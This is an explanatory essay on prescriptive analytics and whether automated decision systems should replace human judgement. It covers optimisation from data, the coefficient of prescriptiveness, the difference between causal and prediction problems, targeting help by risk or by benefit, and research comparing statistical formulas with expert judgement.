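# Whether prescriptive analytics should replace human decision makers

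## What prescriptive analytics is and what the dispute is about

Prescriptive analytics is the use of data, forecasts and a stated objective to select or recommend an action. The objective is the quantity the system maximises or minimises, such as profit, waste or waiting time. A bakery chain uses prescriptive analytics when software calculates how many loaves each shop should order for tomorrow. Firms also use it for stock, transport and staffing. Firms and governments use related systems for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or release before trial.

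The dispute is over how far such systems should replace human decision makers. Advocates hold that the systems decide more accurately and consistently than human experts, and that people should often defer to them. Critics object that the systems discard experience and knowledge of the individual case, and that a government undermines democracy when it hands public decisions to systems nobody can understand.

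### Describing, predicting and prescribing

A shop deciding how much bread to order can use three kinds of analytics. Descriptive analytics summarises the records, showing that on an average Friday last quarter the shop sold 94 loaves and threw away 11. Predictive analytics uses past data to estimate an unknown or future outcome, for example that with rain forecast and the schools closed, the shop will probably sell between 70 and 90 loaves this Friday. Prescriptive analytics gives the amount to order, say 85 loaves. *DeQL* (2026), a paper on a database language for such problems, says the three answer the questions of what happened, what will happen, and what to do. A common variant, described in *Process Analytics* (2025), adds "diagnostic" analytics, which addresses why something happened.

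A forecast alone does not determine the right order. An owner who earns two euros on each sale and loses twenty cents on each stale loaf should order near the top of the forecast range. If the two figures were swapped, the right order would be near the bottom of the same range. Somebody has to supply those figures, along with the aim and the limits, such as how many trays the van holds. The standard definition comes from *The Analytics Journey* (2010), an article by IBM staff for INFORMS, the professional society for operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources). It defines prescriptive analytics as computing high-value actions under a set of objectives, requirements and constraints. Its core is optimisation, which searches the permitted actions for the best one.

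Prescription also needs a different sort of forecast. Sappelli, de Boer and colleagues, in *A Vision on Prescriptive Analytics*, imagine a car dealer who wants to raise profit by five per cent and can look for a new supplier, drop the cheap models or advertise. The dealer has never advertised, so the sales records don't show its effect. The options also interact, because a campaign might attract the buyers who wanted the cheap models. Extending last year's trend solves neither problem. The dealer needs data on past actions and their results, which are often missing.

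Sappelli and colleagues concluded that prescriptive analytics suits fields where physical laws govern events and sensors supply plenty of data, such as oil drilling or scheduling turbine repairs. They thought much more research was needed where human behaviour matters. For policing, they could not settle on an objective, because preventing crime and catching criminals are different aims.

### How forecasting and optimisation met

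Prescriptive analytics combines optimisation and statistical prediction, which developed separately. Operations researchers had optimised schedules and shipments for decades. Statistical prediction applies a fixed rule, derived from past frequencies, to the facts of a case. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl found that such rules generally did at least as well as clinicians. Cheap data and fast computers brought the two fields together. The timeline in INFORMS's *The Analytics Movement* runs from a 2006 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Competing on Analytics", through the launch of the society's own *Analytics* magazine in spring 2008, to its decision in 2010 to join the movement officially. By then, according to the IBM authors, planning problems that had once taken a computer hours or days took minutes, so the answers could be used in the day's decisions. In the same period, some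 enthusiasts claimed that big data made scientific theory unnecessary.

*From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) described a gap between two fields. Operations researchers modelled uncertain demand but made little use of related data, such as web searches and reviews. Machine learning researchers used that data to predict demand but mostly stopped at prediction. In the paper's simulated shipping problem with five warehouses, plans that treated the best single forecast as certain stayed worse than the best achievable, however much data was added. Methods that accounted for the remaining uncertainty eliminated this shortfall.

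Getting from data to a recommended decision is still awkward in practice. *Decisionhouse* (Brucato, Kholodkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary database can list what it costs to ship from each warehouse to each store but cannot work out which routes to use. Analysts must build a separate chain of software for each such problem, and rebuild it when the data or the requirements change.

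### Three things a computer can take over

"Automating a decision" can mean three quite different projects, which the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with college admissions.

A college can automate admissions by writing a rule, such as admitting anyone with a test score above a threshold and at least one extracurricular activity, and having software apply it. It can also train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, so that the software imitates their judgement. Or it can train a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predicted grades. In this third method, the rule comes from data on outcomes rather than from human judgement. Wang and colleagues call this predictive optimization, which means using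 machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions.

These go wrong in different ways. Programmers can mistranslate a written policy or fill its gaps with unauthorised choices. Even a rule that everyone can read may have unintended effects. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benefits rule that rejects anyone out of work for more than six months, and so may reject women on maternity leave. A model that imitates officials copies their biases and cannot learn to see what they missed. A model trained on outcomes can do better than the officials did, but only at predicting the outcome someone chose to record. First-year grades, for example, are a poor measure of what a college wants from its students.

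Only the rule learned from outcomes fits the usual picture of prescriptive analytics, which combines a forecast with an objective, but public debate treats all three as the same thing. For example, *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on the evidence people need to contest algorithmic decisions, includes Indiana's automated welfare system among the disputed benefit systems. Wang and colleagues classify that system as software applying hand-coded rules, with no machine learning and no prediction of the future. Whatever went wrong in Indiana is therefore evidence about taking discretion out of welfare offices, not about whether forecasts fail. Rystrøm and colleagues found similar confusion in research. Many of the widely cited papers they reviewed on AI in government open with the dangers of one type of system and then study another.

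### From advice to replacement

Systems also differ in how much they leave for a person to do. They range from decision support, where the system advises and a person decides, to replacement, where the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes positions along this range with terms from the debate about military drones. A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens until a person gives the command, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but a person watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if there is no oversight.

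In the bread shop, the manager might read the suggested figure and type in the order, the software might send the order at six o'clock unless the manager stops it, or the software might send it without the manager's involvement. The second arrangement can move towards replacement without any change to the software if the manager stops checking the orders. European law tries to address this. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as restricting decisions about a person that technical means produce "without meaningful human involvement". Rijo links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions of this kind.

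What the system replaces also matters. According to the textbook chapter, one person seldom decides alone in hiring, lending and admissions. Institutions make these decisions through formal rules, several officials and some chance to object, and they adopted such procedures because individual judgement is inconsistent and hard to inspect. Advocates usually compare the software with a lone expert following a hunch, but a fair comparison is with the whole institution, including its process for handling objections.

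### McAfee's thesis

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argued bluntly for replacement in a *Harvard Business Review* blog post of 9 December 2013, "Big Data's Biggest Challenge? Convincing People NOT to Trust Their Judgment". Its opening rule, as quoted in *Are you smarter than an algorithm?* (2014), a post on the blog of the analytics vendor SAS, was that the more data there are, the less human judgement should count. McAfee wanted people to turn many decisions, "both the trivial and the consequential", over to algorithms, and saw "no controversy anymore" about whether the results would be better.

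The argument rests on two empirical claims. The first is that algorithms predict better than experts. McAfee's examples included parole boards, which do worse than a formula at identifying prisoners who will reoffend. The second is that experts who second-guess an algorithm "generally do worse than the algorithm alone would". The second claim is more radical because it rules out the obvious compromise, in which a system advises and a person makes the final decision. If experts' corrections make the output worse on average, this arrangement performs worse than the system alone.

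The weak point is the move from predictions to decisions. A formula may estimate a prisoner's chance of reoffending better than a parole board does, but better prediction doesn't settle how high a chance should keep someone in prison, just as a sales forecast doesn't determine the cost of a stale loaf. People who promise "better results" assume agreement on what counts as a good result, and there is mostly such agreement about bread but less about parole.

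McAfee narrowed the thesis in a follow-up post a month later. *Should We Use the Data, Or Should the Data Use Us?* (Lawson, 2014) reports that the post adopted two conditions for sound intuition from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Anaesthetists have a better chance of developing good intuition than radiologists, because they see at once how their choices affect a patient, while radiologists often never learn whether a reading was right. McAfee's concession is smaller than it seems, since statistical rules also have the most to learn from when the environment is regular and feedback is prompt.

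Kellen (2014) soon replied in *Big Data Rule 1* by reversing the rule, arguing that as data grow, the human judgement that remains becomes more important. McAfee had not always sounded so severe. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, recalls that *The Second Machine Age*, which McAfee wrote with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, presented freestyle chess as a model of people and machines working together. Collins found that account too optimistic and thought their later book, *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, came closer to his own advice not to interfere with the computer.

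### Two families of objection

One group of objections is epistemological and concerns what information such systems can take into account and what they leave out. Whoever automates a decision has to choose in advance which facts will count. The textbook chapter describes an assessor filling in a form that determined how much home care a sick person would receive. In the field for foot problems, the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. Any human decision maker who met the applicant would have seen that this was absurd, but the form had no place to record that. Practitioners also have tacit knowledge, things they know how to do or notice but cannot fully state, and so cannot enter into a form.

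Defenders of replacement can accept that people sometimes know facts the data leaves out. Kahneman, quoted in the SAS post, says experts feel entitled to overrule the algorithm because they have extra information about the case, "but they are wrong more often than not". The dispute is therefore about whether people use such facts well enough, and often enough, to make up for the errors they introduce.

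The other family is democratic and concerns who may decide and who can demand that the decision be justified. The issue is legitimacy, the moral right of an authority to make and enforce a decision, whether or not the decision is correct. A stranger who guessed every verdict correctly would still have no right to sentence anyone. According to the textbook chapter, software makes the problem worse by spreading responsibility among so many people that no one seems to have made the decision. Danaher worries about "algocracy", his term for government in which algorithms limit people's participation in, and understanding of, public decisions.

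More accurate predictions would weaken the epistemological objection but not the democratic one. The two overlap in practice, since an applicant who cannot tell the system about a missing foot has also lost the means to contest its decision. In *Revisiting big data optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing (2026) raise both objections, arguing that measurement error and over-reliance on prediction can produce unfair and opaque outcomes, especially where automated decisions replace human judgement.

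### Which decisions are at stake

Restocking is among the milder cases. Bertsimas and Kallus worked with a media distributor that manages stock at roughly 50,000 retail locations and ships about a billion units a year, too many for staff to consider item by item. The aim is clear, the results arrive within weeks, and a mistake costs money.

Decisions about people are harder on every count. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists loans, insurance, job interviews, college admissions and criminal risk assessment among the decisions that automated systems now inform. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns on the issue, adds decisions by landlords, government agencies and the police. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found many predictive systems in use. One is COMPAS, which American courts use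 before trial to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again or fail to appear. Such scores usually go to a judge, who still makes the bail decision, so they are closer to decision support than to automated decision-making.

Software comes closer to replacing human decision makers in welfare benefits, where automation has a long record of problems. *Beyond Explanation* counts thirty disputed cases in this field alone. They include Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system; Australia's Robodebt scheme, which led to a royal commission; and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, after which the government resigned in 2021. The count shows how far automation has spread across countries and programmes. It doesn't show what share of benefit decisions software makes or how often it gets them right, because a list of disputes leaves out systems that work well or whose errors nobody has noticed.

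## How data are turned into a prescribed action

A shop that wants software to place tomorrow's order has to supply three things: the facts it has this evening, the orders it could place, and what each order would cost it at each level of demand. Bertsimas and Kallus put these into a compact form. The facts are x, and might include the day of the week, the weather forecast and recent sales. The decision is z, the number of units to order. Y is the quantity nobody knows yet, here tomorrow's demand. A cost function, c(z; Y), gives the cost of having ordered z when demand turns out to be Y. (A shop that cares about profit can count profit as a negative cost.) The software observes x and then chooses the z that minimises

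E[c(z; Y) | X = x]

This is the expected cost of the order, averaged over all the levels of demand that are possible on a day with those facts.

The formula finds the order that is best given only the information in x. If nobody recorded tomorrow's street festival, the software will find the best order for an ordinary Saturday.

### Learning from similar days

No shop knows the true probabilities in that formula. It has a list of past days, each with its facts and the demand that followed, but today's exact combination of facts has probably never occurred before. Bertsimas and Kallus therefore weight each past day by how closely it resembles today, then choose the order with the lowest weighted average cost over those days. If the past demands are y1 to yN and their weights are w1 to wN, the software chooses the order z that minimises w1·c(z; y1) + … + wN·c(z; yN).

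The simplest way to set the weights is to pick a fixed number of the most similar days, say five, count them equally and ignore the rest. Another way is to use a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions (is it a Friday? is rain forecast?) that sorts the past days into groups. Only the days in today's group count, all equally. A random forest builds hundreds of these trees from random portions of the data and averages their weights, so a past day counts for more if it often lands in the same group as today.

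All of these are standard forecasting tools. A forecaster would use the weights to average past demand into one number. Bertsimas and Kallus apply the weights to the costs instead, so the software uses the whole spread of past outcomes to choose an order.

They proved that, under mild conditions, several versions of the method approach the best achievable cost as data accumulate. They had no such proof for trees and forests, although these did well in their simulations. The method also needs a fair amount of past data. In their simulated shipping problem, with fewer than about 64 past cases, ignoring x did at least as well as looking for similar cases. Adding irrelevant facts to x made some versions worse, because cases then looked similar or different for reasons unrelated to demand. Trees and forests mostly filtered out the irrelevant facts.

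### Why the best forecast is not the best order

Suppose a bakery buys cakes for 5 euros, sells them for 10, and throws away any left at closing time. The software finds five past days similar to tomorrow, when customers wanted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 cakes. The average, 40, is the best single forecast by the usual standard, which penalises the square of the error, so it's natural to order 40.

| Cakes ordered | Average sold | Average profit (euros) |
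|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 18 | 80 |
| 30 | 24 | 90 |
| 40 | 28 | 80 |
| 100 | 40 | −100 |

Ordering 30 earns more. The day with 100 customers pulls the average up, but on most days the extra cakes are thrown away. Thirty is the right number because the thirtieth cake sells on three days out of five, so it brings in 6 euros on average and costs 5. The thirty-first sells on two days out of five, so it brings in only 4 euros on average and also costs 5.

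Using the median of the five days, 30, as the forecast would give the bakery the right order only because, at these prices, a missed sale and a wasted cake both cost 5 euros. If the cakes cost 1 euro each, the hundredth cake would bring in 2 euros on average, so the bakery should order 100, even though the five days are the same.

### Measuring what the data contribute

Bertsimas and Kallus defined the coefficient of prescriptiveness, P, to measure how much the facts in x improve decisions. It compares three policies on data not used in training: the method under test, a "data-poor" policy that uses past demand but ignores x, and a perfect-foresight policy that always orders the right amount.

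P = 1 − (cost of the method − cost of perfect foresight) / (cost of the data-poor policy − cost of perfect foresight)

A P of 1 means the method did as well as perfect foresight, 0 means it did no better than ignoring x, and a negative P means it did worse. Suppose the bakery's best fixed order across the whole year, quiet days included, is 10 cakes. Suppose also that five new days like tomorrow bring the same demands as before. Ordering 10 then earns 50 euros a day, the method's order of 30 earns 90, and perfect foresight would earn 200. The method gains 40 of the possible 150 euros, so P is about 0.27.

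Bertsimas and Kallus tested the method on records from the media distributor they worked with, whose main problem was shelf space. Discs were cheap to make, so overstocking one film mattered mainly because it lost sales of another that had sold out. The aim was therefore to sell as many units as possible from the available space. The software used 91 facts about each film and shop, including past sales, local Google searches, box-office takings and reviews. The number of people who had rated a film online predicted its sales much better than how highly they had rated it. The test replayed 150 weeks of history at just under 20,000 European locations, using only data from before each week, and the method achieved a P of 0.88. In the four locations that the paper reports separately, it scored between 0.85 and 0.90, while a policy based on single forecasts from the same data scored between 0.40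 and 0.57.

The 88% means that the method covered 88% of the distance between the data-poor policy and perfect foresight, not that sales rose by 88% or that 88% of the orders were right. That distance might be many sales or few, and the company kept its sales figures confidential. P doesn't compare the software with the people who had been placing the orders, so it can't show which did better. It also takes the cost function as given, so software that efficiently optimizes for the wrong aim gets a high score.

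The test was a simulation. The records showed only sales, so nobody knows how many more customers wanted a film once it had sold out. The method corrects for this in training, but to score the results, Bertsimas and Kallus had to assume that each display held only a quarter of its real capacity, so that the recorded sales would nearly always exceed what the simulated display could supply.

Jiang, Tian and Wang (2026), in *On the coefficients of prescriptiveness in contextual optimization*, point out two more problems with P. First, the highest achievable P differs from problem to problem and is usually unknown. It is 0.27 in the bakery, because nothing in the records distinguishes the day that sells 100 cakes from the day that sells 10, and it was about 0.46 in Bertsimas and Kallus's simulated shipping problem. So a P of 0.45 could be close to perfect in one business and poor in another.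 Second, P depends on which past days happen to be in the data. For the first problem, Jiang and colleagues propose replacing perfect foresight with the best result achievable given x, so that ideal use of the data scores 1 in every problem, as the bakery's order of 30 would. For the second, they propose averaging the score over many training sets.

### An ordering system in daily use

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has used since October 2025 to manage restocking for every product whose stock it controls on its Tmall platform. It covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million separate stock levels. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out ordering policies on simulated histories and adjusts them according to the results. It turns data directly into an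 order, without a separate optimisation step for each product.

This kind of software was slow to train and made obvious mistakes when its neural network (a large adjustable formula fitted to data) chose order quantities directly. The fix, an old idea from inventory theory, was to have the network set a target stock level and then order the difference between that target and what is already in the warehouse or on its way. This discourages large orders for goods that Alibaba already has plenty of. The software that took over the ordering therefore works partly because people built their own understanding of ordering into it.

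Even here the costs aren't fully known. The textbook cost function needs a price for each missed sale and each unsold unit, and Xie and colleagues say these are hard to quantify, partly because nobody observes how much more would have sold if a product had been in stock. Alibaba instead tracks how often products run out and how many days stock sits in the warehouse. Somebody at Alibaba had to decide how to weigh these two measures, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the company's objective treats a drop of one percentage point in stockouts as worth about two fewer days of storage.

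A pilot in July 2024 cut average storage time by 9.5 days and slightly reduced stockouts. But Alibaba had picked those products because their stock was in bad shape, so they had more room to improve than most and might have recovered somewhat anyway. In the wider rollout in April 2025, storage time fell by only about one day for imported goods and two for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimated that this saved 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. The comparison was with a simulation of Alibaba's previous software, so these results show that one algorithm beat another, but not whether it would beat human buyers.

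### When the action changes the outcome

So far the order has had no effect on demand, since the number of cakes a bakery orders doesn't change how many customers want them. Price does affect demand, because raising it drives some customers away. Demand is now Y(z), the demand that would occur if the shop charged price z, and the records show it only for the price the shop actually charged.

More data of the same kind can't close this gap. Suppose the owner always raised prices during festivals. The records would show high prices alongside high sales, and software without data on the festivals might predict that raising prices increases sales. Bertsimas and Kallus note that the same records can fit several accounts of how price affects demand, each with a different best price. Their method therefore assumes ignorability, which means that x includes everything that influenced both past decisions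 and demand. They think this is reasonable for a firm whose managers worked from recorded figures. It's much less reasonable where the decision maker also reacted to things nobody wrote down, such as a defendant's manner in court. Setting some prices at random and observing the sales is a safer way to satisfy the assumption.

### Umbrellas, rain dances and knee replacements

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that many public decisions avoid this difficulty. In their example, someone facing a drought who is considering a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows what it does if it rains.

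Their mathematics makes the same distinction. Write X0 for the action, Y for the outcome and π(X0, Y) for the payoff. The effect of changing the action is

dπ/dX0 = ∂π/∂X0 + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X0)

The first term is the action's direct value, such as staying dry, which depends on Y and so requires a prediction. The second is the value of changing Y, which requires knowing how the action affects Y. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, because its only value would come from bringing rain.

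Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and means months of painful recovery, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They took the insurance records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, trained a model on two-thirds of them, and predicted which of the rest would die between one and twelve months after the operation. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. Overall, about 4% of patients died in that window, but the rate was 24% among the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They estimated that, across Medicare, giving those patients' operations to eligible people at typical risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533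 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues reply that few real policy problems are like the umbrella example. In their analysis, they found none where one could identify the best intervention without modelling cause and effect. They object that the model in the surgery example predicts who will die but not who will benefit. Some patients survive the year but have severe complications, and people recover at different speeds. Some would also accept a high risk of dying for a chance to walk without pain, and the model does not account for that preference. For each futile operation avoided, nearly four people would lose their place because of a wrong prediction. They concede that their objection is weaker if the proposal covers only the 1% of patients at highest risk.

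Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They checked whether the riskiest patients might also gain the most from the operation, using signs of need such as doctor's visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections, and found no significant difference by predicted risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but these signs measure how much treatment people sought before the operation, not how much the operation helped them.

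An umbrella problem has two requirements: the action must not change the outcome being predicted, and the value of the action must be clear once the outcome is known. Knee surgery roughly meets the first, since a new knee probably has little effect on whether someone dies of heart failure eight months later. It meets the second only for patients who die soon, because knowing that a patient survived doesn't show how much the operation helped. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that this isn't a pure prediction problem, although the forecast could still help a surgeon and patient discuss whether to go ahead. Their claim is about decisions that concern people, however, and a great many other decisions, such as ordering cakes, come close to meeting both requirements.

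Prediction may also be nearly enough in some social programmes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests as an example a scheme in Los Angeles that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a sizeable cash payment. If the money prevents homelessness for almost anyone who gets it, the scheme only needs to predict who would otherwise lose their home. Only evidence about the effect of the payments can show whether it does.

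### Who should get the help

When help is limited and works better for some people than others, a forecast of who will do badly can be the wrong way to decide who gets it. Suppose a college can offer intensive advising to only one of two students. Without advising, Anna has a 90% chance of dropping out and Ben has a 50% chance. Advising would cut Anna's risk to 88% and Ben's to 30%. A system that ranks students by risk would pick Anna, but one that ranks them by how much advising would help would pick Ben.

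With a hundred students like each of them and a hundred places, targeting by risk would prevent 2 dropouts and targeting by benefit would prevent 20. A perfectly accurate forecast of who will drop out would not change these numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a student like Anna may be very likely to leave, and hard to help, because she is planning to move to another city.

Let Y(0) be the outcome without the help and Y(1) the outcome with it. Targeting by risk ranks people by E[Y(0)|X], the expected outcome without the help. Targeting by benefit ranks them by the treatment effect, E[Y(1)−Y(0)|X], the expected change in outcome due to the help. Because dropping out is a bad outcome, the most negative effect ranks first, so Ben (−20 percentage points) comes before Anna (−2).

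Many systems estimate neither of these. They predict Y from past records in which some people had already received help. If the college has been advising its most troubled students for years, their dropout rate in the records is lower than it would have been without advising, and a model trained on those records may rank them as safe. Liu and colleagues warn that such a model can also fail when a college changes its advising programme, or when another college with a different programme buys the software.

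In real programmes, the people at highest risk are not always those who benefit most from help. Liu and colleagues discuss an American scheme that scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on it, and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. An earlier study had improved the predictions, but found that predicted time on benefit was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, officials used risk scores to recommend which defendants to supervise before trial. Supervision seemed to increase the chance of turning up in court somewhat more for riskier defendants. But the estimated effect was also larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic ones, a difference that ranking by risk does not account for.

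There are still good reasons to target by risk. Many people think help should go first to whoever is worst off, even if others would benefit more. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts this as a legitimate value but argues that an organisation should choose it openly rather than inherit it from whatever tool it adopts. Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without advising, so estimating benefit requires comparing similar students who did and didn't receive it, and there may not be enough of them.

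*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares targeting people by risk with targeting them by expected benefit. Targeting by risk generally did better than handing out help at random. Real data sets often contained too little information to predict reliably who would benefit. But in simulations with more accurate estimates of benefit, targeting by benefit did better than targeting by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping people at high risk regardless of the result. So an agency with poor data may be right to use risk for now, but it shouldn't describe the people at the top of its list as those it can help most.

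### Where full automation is easiest to defend

The case for letting software act without a person deciding is strongest when the costs are known, feedback is quick, errors are reversible and the people affected agree on the objective. Ordering cakes meets all these conditions fairly well. The owner sees by closing time whether the order was wrong and can adjust the next day's, and customers have no serious objection to the bakery trying to make a profit.

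Quick feedback and reversible errors also help when the effects of an action are unknown. A chain of bakeries can charge different prices in different branches for a week to learn how price affects demand. A lender who wants to learn how interest rates affect repayment may have to wait years, as Wang and colleagues note, and in the meantime some borrowers will have defaulted on loans they could have repaid on better terms. Alibaba's situation is closer to the bakery's. It aims to retrain its system about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so a failing policy needn't stay in place for long.

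Knee surgery is at the other end. The result takes a year or more to judge, a patient can't get back a year spent in pain, and patients disagree about what risks are worth taking. College advising is in between. A college could assign advising places by lottery among similar students for a year and learn a good deal about whom advising helps, and an unnecessary offer of advice does little harm. But the college couldn't learn from the lottery whether it owes a place to Anna, who is more likely to drop out, or to Ben, whom advising is more likely to keep in college.

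## Why statistical rules beat experts on average

The main evidence for replacing people comes from studies in which a formula and a group of experts predict the same outcomes and researchers compare how often each is right. These studies began nearly a hundred years ago, long before systems like Alibaba's, and the experts have seldom been more accurate than the formula.

### A parole score from 1928

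In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons to find what distinguished those who kept the terms of their parole from those who broke them. He chose 21 facts that a clerk could read off a file, including the type of crime, the man's age, his previous offences, the size of his community and his father's nationality. Each favourable fact added one point to the man's score.

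The criminologist Karl Schuessler later reprinted Burgess's results for 1,000 of the men.

| Favourable factors | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Prison psychiatrists had also judged the prisoners, and could call a case doubtful. Two of them were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure.

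Sources disagree on how accurate the score was compared with the psychiatrists. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives 86% for predicted successes and 51% for predicted failures. Paul Meehl's figures, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, are 76% and 69%. In the table, predicting success for every man with ten or more favourable factors gives Recht's figures, and lowering the cutoff to seven gives Meehl's. With the higher cutoff, the score was at least as accurate as both psychiatrists on predicted successes and predicted failures. With the lower one, it was slightly less accurate on successes and much more accurate on failures. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left out an unknown number of doubtful cases.

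The score was less impressive as a yes-or-no predictor. With the cutoff at seven, it was right 75.7% of the time, but predicting success for everybody would have been right about 71.5% of the time, because that share of the men kept their parole. It did well at separating a group in which one man in 68 violated parole from a group in which three in four did.

Burgess also already knew the men's outcomes, so he wasn't strictly forecasting them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that this hardly matters because the sample was so large and Burgess didn't fine-tune the points.

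Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* reports that Illinois soon hired sociologists to apply the method to every male prisoner in the state penitentiary who came before the parole board. The board still made the decisions, so the method was decision support. Burgess hoped the score would make parole less political and more generous, but he did not think accuracy alone could justify a parole system. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, he wrote that in a democracy every public policy finally has to pass the test of public opinion.

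### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl asked whether experts or formulas generally predict more accurately when both have the same recorded facts about a person and only a few outcomes are possible.

The restriction to questions with a fixed list of answers matters because Meehl thought experts indispensable for open-ended ones, such as "What should this patient talk about in therapy?" A question like "Will he violate parole?" has only two possible answers, and anyone can check later which was right. The restriction on facts still allows subjective impressions. Meehl separated the kind of information from the way of combining it, so the formula may use a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, provided someone writes it down.

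In one early study, experts could judge the traits that mattered but couldn't combine them into accurate predictions. Skilled readers of case files rated clients on several fairly complex traits and predicted which clients would make progress. Their predictions were no better than chance, and the readers didn't agree with one another. Yet a crude index that combined ratings from the files predicted progress quite well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new set of 47 cases (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one).

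Many psychologists thought it was a mistake to predict an individual's behaviour from group statistics. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes at work in his own life make him either certain to reoffend or certain not to. When doctors made a similar complaint, the medical statistician Bradford Hill asked how, if every patient is unique, anyone could choose a treatment on the basis of earlier patients. Experts who rely on experience also generalise from past cases, usually from fewer of them and without keeping count.

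Grove and Meehl make the point with a grimmer example. A dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers. One has one loaded chamber and the other has five. The prisoner will play only once and will either live or die, but the odds still matter. This seems right as an answer to Allport, because it shows that group frequencies are worth using when nothing better is available. An expert may still know something about the case that changes the odds.

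Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected. In all but one, the formula did better than the experts or about as well. Grove and Meehl later said that the exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl's own summary was cautious. Nearly all the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from serious mental illness or success in training. Little was known about how good the clinicians were. Some formulas were tested on the same people they had been fitted to, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

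Individual results could be modest. Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-term grades with those of a clerk who put each student's aptitude score and school rank into an equation. The counsellors had the same two numbers plus questionnaires, further tests and an interview. The two methods did equally well for the 89 women. For the 73 men, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with grades, and the counsellors' had 0.35. Meehl judged in 1954 that there was no significant difference, while Grove and Meehl later described the men's result as significant. The 1954 reading is safer with so few students, but even a tie counts against the counsellors because they had much more information.

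### Counting the studies

Meehl's book prompted many further comparisons, and two groups of researchers later pooled them. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies on health and human behaviour, including medical diagnosis, parole and business failure. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) concentrated on counselling and mental health, and Recht summarises the results of their 48 comparisons.

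| | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the first row, a clear win meant a gap of roughly 60% correct predictions against 50%. The 6% for experts is the figure most favourable to the formulas. When Grove and colleagues analysed the same studies in other ways, experts were clearly ahead in as many as 16%, and formulas in as few as 33%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

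In about half the studies neither side had a clear advantage, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. Advocates usually favor the formula in those cases because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But formulas aren't always cheaper. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, when a clinician paid $30 an hour could do it in 10 to 40 minutes.

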